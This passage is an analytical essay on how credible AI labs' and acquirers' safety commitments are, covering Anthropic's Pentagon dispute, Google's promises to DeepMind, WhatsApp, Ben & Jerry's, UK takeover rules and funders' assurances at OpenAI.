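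If 90% of committed labs and 60% of uncommitted ones would shelve a model with these faults, shelving it raises the chance of commitment in the running example from 30% to 39%. Releasing it would have lowered the chance to about 10%. Shelving the model would be stronger evidence of commitment if OpenAI's own tests had shown that customers preferred it to the one already on sale. Evaluators inside the company may be able to find out whether they did, and a founder could ask them.

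Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to explain as ordinary quality control. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks in April 2026 but did not put the model on general sale. The model was so good at attacking computer systems that Anthropic offered it only to selected technology partners, who could use it to strengthen their defences first.

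The model worked, and most of the danger was to people who weren't Anthropic's customers. Profit gives a company less reason to prevent that kind of harm. Still, Anthropic got a lot of attention for having a model too dangerous to release. It was also so short of chips that spring that it might have struggled to serve the model widely anyway.

### Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clear recent case of an AI company giving up revenue under pressure. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

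Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk. Amodei refused to drop the limits, and in February 2026 Hegseth carried out the threat. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, so the restrictions stayed in place. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Anthropic was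 considering a further appeal.

The $200 million contract was a small part of what Anthropic put at risk. Even if all of it had been paid in one year, it would have been less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in February. The designation threatened much more, since many large companies do some work for the Pentagon and might have found it simpler to drop Claude altogether. Anthropic knew about this threat when it refused, which makes the refusal better evidence of commitment than a loss it hadn't foreseen.

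### Other reasons to refuse

Publicity offset some of Anthropic's losses. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. But an uncommitted company would have had to bet that new customers would outweigh a blacklisting by its own government, which was much riskier than signing a pledge.

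Recruitment may have been a stronger motive. Leading AI researchers are scarce, many dislike weapons work, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same limits. Anthropic's own staff might have left if it had dropped those limits. The company could have refused solely to keep its best people, although its staff's commitment would then have held it to its position.

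Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and a supplier might reasonably fear being blamed for an accident. This concern explains the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance, because language models are already good at sifting through large amounts of personal data.

Of the common explanations, only regulation doesn't fit this case, because the government was punishing the company for its restraint. Banks, by contrast, may buy impact funds because the government rewards them for it.

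The refusal showed that Anthropic was willing to lose money over how a customer used its models, but a funder worried about the pace of development learned little from it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) pointed out that in the same week, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model.

Suppose 40% of committed labs and 8% of uncommitted ones would have refused in Anthropic's place. The refusal then raises the probability that Anthropic is committed from 30% to 68%. If, as a sceptic might think, publicity and recruitment would have persuaded 20% of uncommitted labs to refuse, the probability rises only to 46%.

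### What rivals and investors did

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks soon after the designation. Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard, which allowed all lawful uses. Altman said that OpenAI's contract also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the wording OpenAI published restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. A supplier gives up nothing by accepting a limit that repeats existing rules, and the limit may disappear if the government changes those rules.

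Accepting the contract is only weak evidence that OpenAI or xAI is uncommitted. With the first set of figures above, 60% of committed labs and 92% of uncommitted ones would have accepted, so acceptance lowers the chance that a lab is committed from 30% to about 22%. A committed lab might accept because it believes that elected governments should decide how to use weapons, or that it could prevent more harm by staying involved.

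Anthropic's investors mostly stood by it. Some reportedly urged Amodei in early March to calm the dispute, but in April Google promised the company $40 billion. That promise is weak evidence that Google cares about safety, because Anthropic's sales were growing so quickly that an investor interested only in profit would also have wanted to invest more.

Microsoft gave somewhat better evidence of commitment. It had invested in Anthropic, but it also sells software and computing to the Pentagon, and it risked annoying one of its largest customers when it filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March. The filing also has a commercial explanation, since Microsoft sells Claude to its customers and any Pentagon supplier would want to limit the government's power to blacklist companies.

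### How hard each action is to fake

The table ranks partners' actions from easiest to hardest to fake, based on how much more an uncommitted partner would have to give up than a committed one to take each action.

Several of the ranks are based on only one or two cases, and circumstances could change the order. For example, withholding a safe, popular model for a year would belong near the bottom of the table, among the actions that are hardest to fake. The final rank is based mainly on theory, because AI companies' best-known attempts to give up control have turned out to be reversible or to have required little sacrifice.

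| Rank | Action | Why an uncommitted partner might do it too | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest to fake) | Public statements and pledges | They cost little and can attract customers | Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that American signatories' portfolios were no better than other investors' |
| 2 | Published policies and safety reports | The company chooses what to publish | Wang and colleagues found scores from 13% to 83%, but for disclosure rather than conduct |
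| 3 | Money or computing power set aside | The company can announce a budget and not spend it | Leike said OpenAI's promised resources never reached his team |
| 4 | A delayed release | The product may be faulty, or the delay short | OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in alignment tests, but customers wouldn't have wanted its faults either |
| 5 | Returns given up for years | A regulator or politician may be pressing for it | Barber and colleagues found that investors with a mission gave up the most, but those under pressure also gave up 2.3 to 3.3 points |
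| 6 | Revenue refused under pressure | Publicity and easier recruitment may repay part of the loss | Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat of a blacklisting, while OpenAI and xAI accepted broader terms |
| 7 (hardest to fake) | Control given up irrevocably | The partner may expect never to need the control, or the deal may be worth more | No clear case: OpenAI replaced its profit cap, Anthropic's founders and staff can together overrule its trust, and investors accept non-voting shares because the stakes are so valuable |

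## Whether acquirers keep the promises they made to win a deal

An acquirer makes promises to get the founders' consent, which it no longer needs when it has to keep them. Google has owned DeepMind for almost 13 years, which is long enough to see what happened to each promise it made.

### What Google agreed to in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted the deal to ban the use of their technology for military purposes or surveillance, create a board to oversee ethics and safety, and keep the lab in London.

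Google's negotiator found these conditions costly, and each one limited what Google was buying. An acquirer normally expects to use a lab's technology in any product and sell it to any customer. The military ban probably cost Google little revenue in 2014, but it could close off a large market later. A board with outside members might delay a product. Keeping the lab in London would make it harder to combine with Google's AI researchers, many of whom worked in California.

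Google's acceptance was therefore some evidence of commitment. If 90% of committed acquirers and 60% of uncommitted ones would have agreed, the probability of commitment in the running example rises from 30% to 39%. But most of the burden would come later, and a buyer who expects to renegotiate gives up little by agreeing to it.

A contract backed at least one of the conditions. In the 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson revealed that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", under the control of an Ethics Board. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said that all three founders sat on the board.

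The agreement may be strong, but it covers only AGI. Google keeps control of everything short of that, so it could sell a very capable model to anyone without breaking the agreement. The two sides could also argue for years about whether a given system qualifies as AGI, as OpenAI and Microsoft might have done over their own AGI clause.

### A board that met once

Elon Musk hosted the ethics board's only meeting, at SpaceX in 2015. That December he helped found OpenAI to compete with Google. Google's leaders could reasonably feel they had briefed a rival, and had a fair argument for choosing different members.

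Google didn't set up another independent board for DeepMind. TIME reported in 2024 that Google replaced the earlier board with its AI Principles, a company-wide policy that did not rule out military customers. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI, but dropped it within two weeks, after staff objected to one member. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the plan by then was for an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work. Executives can catch careless mistakes, but they are poorly placed to block a plan that their own chief executive wants.

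### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders spent much of the next few years seeking stronger guarantees, in an effort code-named Project Mario. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* describes one proposal for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google and three independents. Each company would have needed at least two of the independents to win a vote, so the most important part of the design would have been who had the power to appoint them.

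Larry Page, who ran Google's parent company, Alphabet, supported giving DeepMind more independence. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, refused. He had a clear business reason. Google's products increasingly depended on AI, and a separate DeepMind might have withheld its best work from the company.

Hassabis and Suleyman also sought $5 billion in outside money to take DeepMind out of Google, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so $5 billion would have covered more than a decade of losses at that rate, although the cost of training AI models was about to rise enormously.

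The money made a threat to leave more believable, but Google owned the company and its technology. The founders' real leverage was that many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have followed him out. Google also had some leverage over the founders. One of Hodson's sources said Alphabet had added two years to the time they had to stay to get all their money from the sale.

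In 2018 Google and DeepMind drew up a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main terms that usually isn't binding. Google never carried it out. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab.

Google did provide the money and computing power that had probably attracted Hassabis most. DeepMind could pursue long research projects without worrying much about revenue, and Hassabis told Axios that it felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". Google had good reason to keep that part of the bargain, since it gained from the research.

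### A promise about hospital data

A smaller episode in 2018 tested whether DeepMind's leaders could make promises on Google's behalf. Suleyman ran DeepMind Health, which was developing an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Because the work required sensitive medical records, he wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also set up an independent panel to review the project.

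In November 2018 Google announced its own health division. Five days later, news came that DeepMind Health would become part of it. Hodson found that the partner hospitals had received only three days' notice. DeepMind replied that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that the change didn't allow Google to use the data in other products.

Suleyman may have been sincere, and the data may have stayed separate, but the hospitals had relied on an assurance from someone who didn't control whether the division would remain outside Google. The review panel couldn't prevent the move either. One member had already resigned in 2017 over concerns that the panel was window-dressing, although its chair thought its freedom to speak publicly made it unusually strong.

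### How the military ban wore away

The ban on military use ended in stages. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google chose not to renew its contract. It also published its AI Principles, which, as quoted by DatacenterDynamics, ruled out weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms". Staff welcomed the principles as a new restriction, but for DeepMind's technology they were looser than the 2014 condition, because a military could now be a customer if it used the technology for other purposes.

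Google's cloud business sold AI services containing DeepMind technology to several governments, including Israel's. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to cut off military users. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, answered that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Her answer covered only DeepMind's own actions, so it was narrower than the 2014 condition, which had covered anyone's use of the technology. Google workers also told TIME that the company could see little of what government customers did on its systems, so it might not have been able to detect a breach.

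In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis defended the change in a blog post written with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Hassabis may sincerely have changed his mind as the international situation worsened. But he had helped obtain the 2014 promise and was now publicly arguing for dropping its successor, and employees who had joined DeepMind because of that promise had no way to enforce it.

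On 27 April 2026, Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon that lets the military use Gemini, Google's main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the agreement amends an existing contract (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" what the government does (Engadget, *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*).

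Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Bullock thought OpenAI's published terms gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, although OpenAI had released less of its contract. Google says that providing its commercial models on standard terms is a responsible way to support national security.

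In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The review evidently still had some influence, though the contest was worth very little to a company of Google's size.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried for months to stop the Pentagon agreement and resigned in June. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that after the signing Hassabis insisted the company's AI principles "haven't changed". The managers may have believed what they said, but the decision wasn't theirs. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left over military contracts that autumn, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

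### The change of leadership in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, would run the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had worked at DeepMind since before the sale, so Google did not put an outsider in charge, but nobody took over the title of DeepMind chief executive.

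Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

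Neither side can prove its case, because Google never defined autonomy in a way that anyone could check. A founder who wanted to protect autonomy could specify who sets the lab's research budget, who can cancel a project and who can stop a release. The London condition is easier to judge. DeepMind still has a large office there, so Google has kept its promise about location, even if more of the important decisions now happen in California.

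Two unions applied on 12 November for a ballot at DeepMind's British operation after talks on voluntary recognition failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. The union would represent 1,000 to 1,200 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported in December that organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Employees could enforce this right themselves, unlike the 2014 conditions, but it would not stop the Pentagon from using existing models.

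### Insincerity, drift and lack of authority

A promise can fail because the person who made it didn't mean it, because their commitment drifted over time, or because they lacked the authority to keep it. The table gives the most likely explanation for each promise connected with DeepMind.

| Promise | What happened | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No military use or surveillance | Google narrowed it in 2018 and allowed classified military use in 2026 | Drift |
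| Ethics and safety board | It met once, and Google's own executives took over its role | Insincerity or early drift |
| More independence, as in the 2018 term sheet | Alphabet ended the talks in 2021 | Page's support didn't bind Google |
| Patient data separate from Google | DeepMind Health became part of Google | Suleyman couldn't bind Google |
| Google won't give in to the Pentagon | Google signed | DeepMind's managers couldn't bind Google |
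| A base in London | The office remains | Kept so far |

Timing helps show whether an acquirer was insincere or its priorities drifted. An acquirer that never meant to keep a promise has no reason to wait before breaking it, while one whose priorities drift will usually keep it until something changes. Google retreated from its promise on military work after its cloud business had grown, competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them. But the ethics board stopped meeting within two years of the sale, before Google faced much competition in AI. Musk's conduct explains why Google might have wanted different members, but not why it went without independent ones.

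Page's support for DeepMind's independence is harder to classify, because he did have the power to act on it. He was Pichai's boss until December 2019, and he and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, held a majority of Alphabet's votes. He apparently didn't care enough about the plan to overrule Pichai, who was running the business. A founder who hears that the owner is sympathetic should find out whether the owner has ever overruled a senior executive over something similar.

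A promise meant to last many years is vulnerable even if the risk in any one year is small. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a new leader, a new competitor or a large contract leads the acquirer to break it. The promise then has about a 28% chance of lasting 12 years (0.9^12), roughly the time between the sale and the Pentagon agreement.

### Why breaking a promise can pay

Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that an acquirer's profit can come partly from breaking promises that the old managers would have kept. Companies depend on unwritten understandings, such as a worker's expectation that years of loyalty will bring better pay later. Managers honour these understandings if they want people to keep trusting them. An acquirer can profit by installing managers who break them. For example, Shleifer and Summers estimated that in Carl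 Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA, cuts to union pay were worth more than the premium Icahn paid for the shares.

Suppose a lab's researchers accept $30 million a year less in total pay because its founders have promised never to do military work. Military contracts would earn the lab $50 million a year in profit. An acquirer that breaks the promise has to raise pay by $30 million a year to keep its staff, so it gains $20 million a year. If it discounts future profit at 10% a year, that gain is worth $200 million today. A bidder that plans to break the promise can therefore offer up to $200 million more for the lab than an otherwise identical bidder that plans to keep it.

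The highest offer may therefore come from the bidder who expects to break the most promises. Broken promises also hurt other labs, because researchers who have seen one buyer break its word will want more pay up front from the next lab that makes a similar promise.

Most takeover premiums probably don't come from broken promises. Rosett (1990), in *Do Union Wealth Concessions Explain Takeover Premiums?*, examined union contracts and found that pay concessions explained only a small part of shareholders' gains. But pay is only one kind of promise, and an acquirer could gain far more by breaking a safety commitment.

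Hart and Zingales (2017) described a related problem, "amoral drift", in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They argued that a takeover can make a company less ethical even when most of its shareholders would vote against the change.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 equal shareholders. It is worth $100 million if it stays out of a harmful business and $110 million if it enters, but entering would do $30 million of harm to other people. If the shareholders vote to stay out, each gives up $10,000 and together they prevent all of that harm. Anyone willing to give up a thirtieth of a cent to spare strangers a dollar of harm should vote against entering.

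Suppose a bidder who plans to enter the harmful business offers $105 million for the company, and will force anyone who holds out to sell later for slightly less. A single shareholder's decision is very unlikely to determine whether the bid succeeds. If the others sell, holding out costs that shareholder money and prevents no harm. So even shareholders who would have voted against entering the harmful business sell to the bidder.

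DeepMind's founders had enough influence over their small private company to favour one buyer over another, so amoral drift doesn't explain its sale. Drift is a greater danger to a lab with thousands of public shareholders and nobody who can block a bid. Public markets can also put pressure on a company without a takeover. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a research company and told The New York Times, as Axios reported, that it might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. He thought that would be harder at a public company.

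### Facebook's assurances about WhatsApp

New leadership partly explains what happened to DeepMind, but not what happened to WhatsApp. Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service for $19 billion in February 2014, a few weeks after Google bought DeepMind. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and had promised users privacy. Koum told users nothing would change for them, and Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook would not change how WhatsApp handled users' data.

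In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook had said it couldn't reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that automatic matching was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information. The fine was well under 1% of the purchase price, and it didn't undo the acquisition.

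The founders' contract also gave them some protection. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that they were entitled to all their remaining shares if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp in ways they hadn't approved. When Acton tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring such plans. Acton left in 2017 without going to court and gave up about $850 million. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, began showing ads in WhatsApp in 2025, in a part of the app separate from private chats.

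Zuckerberg ran Facebook throughout and controlled most of its votes, so he could have kept his word. The Commission's finding suggests that Facebook misled people about data from the beginning, whereas it may simply have found advertising too tempting. The contract clause failed because its trigger depended on a disputed distinction between exploring a plan and carrying it out. A trigger that outsiders could observe, such as the first paid advertisement, would have been harder to dispute, but it would have come years too late for Acton.

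### The board Unilever couldn't easily remove

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, it agreed that the ice-cream maker would have an independent board with authority over its social mission and the integrity of its brand. Most of the directors chose their own successors, and the board could take Unilever to court. Unilever controlled the finances and appointed the chief executive.

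For two decades the arrangement mostly worked. The serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company that would continue the sales. Ben & Jerry's board sued, but a judge refused to block the transfer during the case, and they settled that December. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of trying to silence it over Gaza, and later alleged that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's activism.

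In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on board membership and said that the chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer qualified to serve. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder of the brand, had resigned a few months earlier, saying that the independence Unilever had promised was gone.

Ben & Jerry's board outlasted DeepMind's by many years because it could sue and had members with nothing to gain from Unilever's approval. It still couldn't stop Unilever from selling a business or changing the rules for the board's directors. An AI lab's safety board would have the same weakness if the acquirer could move the lab's models, staff or chips to another division.

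### Cadbury, Arm and the Takeover Code

Britain has tried to make acquirers' promises more reliable by changing the Takeover Code, the rules that govern bids for its public companies. The change began with the American food company Kraft's bid for Cadbury in 2009. Cadbury planned to close its Somerdale chocolate factory near Bristol and move production to Poland, but Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. Kraft gained control of Cadbury in early February 2010 and announced the closure about a week later.

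The Takeover Panel, which enforces the Code, accepted that Kraft had honestly believed its statement. It still criticised the company publicly, because Kraft hadn't known enough about Cadbury's plans to have good grounds for the belief. Work on the Polish factories turned out to be too far advanced for Kraft to keep its promise. An acquirer can therefore break a promise that it made sincerely, had the authority to make and still meant to keep, because it hadn't investigated what it was promising. A founder should ask how a bidder has checked that it can keep each promise.

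After the outcry, Kraft promised that for two years it would close no more British factories and make no compulsory redundancies among its British manufacturing workers. It kept that promise, which was specific enough for anyone to check, and Parliament was watching closely.

The Panel tightened its rules in 2011. After the drug company Pfizer made heavily qualified promises about British research in its 2014 bid for AstraZeneca, the Panel went further. Since 2015 the Code has divided a bidder's promises into two groups:

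| | Post-offer undertaking | Statement of intention |
|---|---|---|
| What the bidder says | It will do something, or not do it, for a stated period | It currently plans to do something |
| Standard | Specific and possible to assess objectively | Honest, and based on reasonable grounds |
| If the bidder changes its mind | It must still comply, unless an exception it stated in advance applies | Within 12 months, it must consult the Panel and explain itself publicly |
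| Enforcement | The Panel can require progress reports and an independent supervisor, and can go to court | The Panel can criticise a statement that was misleading when the bidder made it |

The Code's distinction between promises and statements of intention is useful to a founder even where the Code doesn't apply. A bidder can't easily pass off a hope as a promise if it has to say which of the two it is making. If it speaks warmly of a safety policy but will offer it only as a statement of intention, it wants to stay free to depart from that policy.

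SoftBank, the Japanese investor, gave the best-known undertakings when it bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in 2016. It undertook to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years, and it had to report its progress to the Takeover Panel. By the deadline in September 2021, Arm had roughly doubled its British staff.

Six months later, after its planned sale to Nvidia had collapsed, Arm said it would cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. SoftBank had kept its word, but the protection ended when the undertaking did. SoftBank had also planned to expand Arm, so the undertaking may have required little that it wouldn't have done anyway.

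DeepMind was a private company, so the Code wouldn't have covered its sale even if these rules had existed in 2014. Founders selling a private company can write similar terms into the contract and name an arbitrator to do the Panel's job.

### Whom sellers bargain for

Founders can get terms like these only if they ask for them, and most people who sell companies don't. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines more than 100 sales of American public companies to private equity firms, all under state laws that let directors consider employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders when deciding on a sale.

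The directors and executives obtained higher prices for shareholders, and often payments or continuing jobs for themselves. They rarely negotiated protections for employees or anyone else, even though private equity owners often cut costs. When a contract did include protections, the researchers judged that they made little practical difference. Merger contracts commonly state that employees can't enforce the terms that concern them, which leaves the acquirer to decide whether to honor those terms once the old managers have gone.

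DeepMind's founders were unusual in asking for anything on behalf of the public. They were in a stronger position than most sellers because two of the world's richest companies were competing for a small team that would be very hard to replace. But they were also selling their own shares, and they went on to work for the buyer. A research funder worried about a sale could ask to be a party to the safety terms, so that someone not on the acquirer's payroll can enforce them.

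### What the kept promises had in common

The table compares the promises from all five acquisitions.

| Promise | Could outsiders measure it? | Deadline | Who outside the company could enforce it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank will double Arm's British staff | Yes | Five years | The Takeover Panel and the courts | Kept, with job cuts after it expired |
| Kraft will close no more British factories | Yes | Two years | Nobody formally, but Parliament was watching | Kept |
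| Kraft believes it can keep Somerdale open | Yes | None | The Panel, by public criticism only | Broken in about a week |
| Facebook won't change WhatsApp's use of data | Partly | None | The European Commission, but only for misleading it | Broken in two and a half years |
| Unilever will respect Ben & Jerry's board | Partly | None | The board itself, in court | Mostly kept for 20 years, then in dispute |
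| Google won't allow military use of DeepMind's technology | Partly | None | Nobody | Narrowed in four years and abandoned in twelve |

The promises that acquirers kept in full had a measurable target, a deadline and someone outside the company checking. A measurable target alone wasn't enough, since anyone could see whether Somerdale was open and the promise to keep it open was still broken. The power to sue seems to have helped Ben & Jerry's board for a long time, even without a deadline or a precise target.

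These are a handful of famous cases, and broken promises attract more attention than kept ones, so we can't tell from the table how often acquirers keep their word. The features may also have less effect than they appear to, because an acquirer will readily accept a precise, enforceable target if it expects to meet it and insist on vaguer language if it doesn't. Asking for such a target is still useful to a founder, because the acquirer will either bind itself or reveal which promise it expects to find difficult.

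DeepMind's military condition could have barred Google for ten years from giving any defence ministry access to models DeepMind had trained. An outside auditor could have inspected Google's government contracts every year, and a charity with a right to sue could have acted on the findings. Google might well have refused these terms or offered less money.

Even an agreement like that would have ended in 2024, two years before the Pentagon contract. Deadlines make promises easier to enforce, but the decisions that worry safety-minded founders most could come after any deadline an acquirer would accept. Founders might do better to tie the end of the promise to an event, such as an independent finding that certain safeguards work, so that the acquirer can't just wait for it to expire.

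## Whether AI labs keep the promises they made to funders

A funder usually has less power over a lab than an acquirer does, and a donor has the least, because a donation buys no shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised early money from people who feared what advanced AI might do. The labs gave those funders assurances about safety, and enough time has passed to check whether the labs kept their promises.

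### Musk's donations to OpenAI

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, without having to earn a return for anyone. Musk was its co-chair and gave it $38 million in its early years. He could stop giving at any time, but he relied on conversations, emails and OpenAI's nonprofit status, and had no contract specifying what would happen to his money if OpenAI changed its structure.

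By mid-2017 the founders agreed that the lab would need more money than donors were likely to give, and they discussed creating a company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In September Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He wrote that Musk claimed not to want control of AGI but had shown in the negotiations how much control mattered to him. He also wrote that Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation.

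Musk answered that he would stop paying until the others made a firm commitment, because otherwise he was a fool funding their startup. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. But Brockman wrote in private notes that November that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they converted three months later. The notes came out through Musk's later lawsuit, and OpenAI says his lawyers quoted them out of context.

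Musk asked the right question while he could still withhold money, but he accepted enthusiasm as an answer. He could have asked for a veto over any conversion, or required that unspent donations be returned if one took place. The others might have refused, since they already suspected him of wanting too much control.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said his departure would remove a potential conflict with Tesla, his car company, which was doing more work on AI. It also said it was looking for more funders. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm the following year.

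### Open Philanthropy's board seat

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, got more protection than Musk did. In March 2017, it recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of safety and governance with one other director.

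Open Philanthropy (2017) publicly explained its support for OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. It expected the partnership to achieve more than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

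Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders and consulted other labs and safety groups. They judged the leaders "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy. They also disclosed that two of their technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Friends inside a lab can tell a funder things a visitor wouldn't learn. But they have reasons to think well of their employer, and a funder who lives with them will find it awkward to act on a bad impression of the lab.

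Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI informally each year and more fully after three years. It would ask whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. It didn't specify what would count as failing, so almost any lab that employs some good safety researchers could pass.

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't need the money and was really gaining an endorsement. A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* partly supports this, describing Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in, with no pressure to close a deal. Open Philanthropy had considered OpenAI's other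 sources of money an advantage, but they also meant that OpenAI could easily manage without the grant, so a threat to withhold it would have had little effect.

According to the same comment, Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though a director's influence is hard to prove. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked and trained at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. The grant had run out by then, but her seat gave her a vote on who ran OpenAI.

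### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to work on controlling superhuman AI. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike later left in protest.

The 20% applied to OpenAI's computing power in 2023, a fixed amount that the company would soon outgrow. If its computing power grew fourfold each year, it would have 256 times as much after four years, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the new total. The pledge was also hard to measure because OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had, or how much of the 20% the team would get each year.

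Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. Some of these people said nobody had explained how to calculate the share. Sutskever and Leike left in the same month, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company.

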